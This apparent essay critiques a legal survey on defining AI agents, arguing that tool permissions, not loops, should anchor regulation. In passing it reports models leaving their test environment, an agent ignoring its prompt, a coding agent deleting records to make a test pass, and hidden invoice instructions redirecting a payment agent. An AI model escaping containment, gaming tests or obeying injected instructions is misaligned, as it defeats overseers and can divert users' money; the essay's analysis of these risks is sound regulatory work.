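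A bigger difficulty is that we can't judge the stakes from the loop alone. The proof search runs in a loop for a week, proposing steps and reading the checker's results, and at worst it wastes the week. The transfer agent may not need a loop, since the model could read an invoice once and output an account number, and ordinary software could then send the money. A law that started from the tool loop would cover the proof search but miss a transfer agent built this way.

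Osmond and Jego partly accept this, since they attribute a system's capacity for harm to its tool permissions as well as its loop. The permissions are the better starting point for a law. A loop is still a reason for stricter duties, because it lets a system take many steps without review, giving errors more chance to compound.

Their proposed definition also has problems. It describes a system that perceives, plans and acts "with minimal human intervention", though they criticize other definitions for using that vocabulary and for depending on a matter of degree. It also requires the system to be "operating within prescribed instructions and guardrails". OpenAI's models stopped doing that when they left their test environment in July, so on a literal reading the definition no longer covered them once they became dangerous.

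Part of the survey was also out of date when it appeared in March 2026. It criticises NIST for overlooking the architecture of agents, based on a 2023 framework, but NIST's January notice describes a model surrounded by scaffolding and tools. The section on Singapore likewise discusses a general framework from 2020 rather than the one on agents.

### Whether permissions set the limits

Osmond and Jego also claim that an agent's purpose is "strictly bound" by its prompt and the tools it can use. If an agent reads personal data it does not need, they attribute this to the developer's poor access controls, not to the system widening its own purpose. On this view, the ICO's worry about overly broad purposes comes from a misunderstanding.

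The example is an odd one. Data protection law requires the organisation that processes personal data to specify its purposes, so a manager can make a purpose too wide by writing "handle all customer matters" when "answer questions about deliveries" would have been enough. The ICO's concern can therefore be read as being about the same kind of human decision that Osmond and Jego want regulators to examine.

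Their general claim conflates what an agent can access with what it uses that access for. Permissions limit what the agent can access, as long as they work, but do much less to limit how it uses that access. A coding agent with permission to delete records can remove duplicates, as the engineer intended, or remove the records that make a test fail. An attacker who hides instructions in an invoice changes what the transfer agent uses its access for without changing the access itself.

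The prompt is also a weak limit, because the model can fail to follow it, as Replit's agent apparently did. NIST's concern about misaligned objectives would make little sense if the prompt fixed the system's purpose.

Even the limits on an agent's reach sometimes fail, as they did in OpenAI's test runs. Osmond and Jego allow for this by adding that the agent stays within bounds unless the developer failed to build adequate controls. With that exception, no incident could count against their claim, because any escape would show that the controls were inadequate. The claim can still serve as a principle for assigning responsibility, much like AB 316, but it cannot assure an inspector that a particular agent will stay within its permissions.

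Osmond and Jego make a similar argument about memory. Because a deployed model's weights stay fixed, they fear that a law that refers to learning could require a new certificate for a system that "has not changed at all". They are right that the model stays the same, but the scheduled assistant also includes its notes, and after six months these may lead it to act quite differently from the tested version. *AI Agents Under EU Law* treats accumulated memory as a form of adaptiveness, and concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

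The same paper recommends that a company begin with a complete inventory of what its agent can do outside itself, the systems and data it connects to, and the people it affects. This keeps the most useful part of Osmond and Jego's position, since permissions are written down and an auditor can read them. The inventory would list the transfer agent's access to the bank account on its first page. But the company would have to check the inventory against the running system, because such documents can be wrong, as Anthropic's were when they described the environment for its test runs as having no internet connection.
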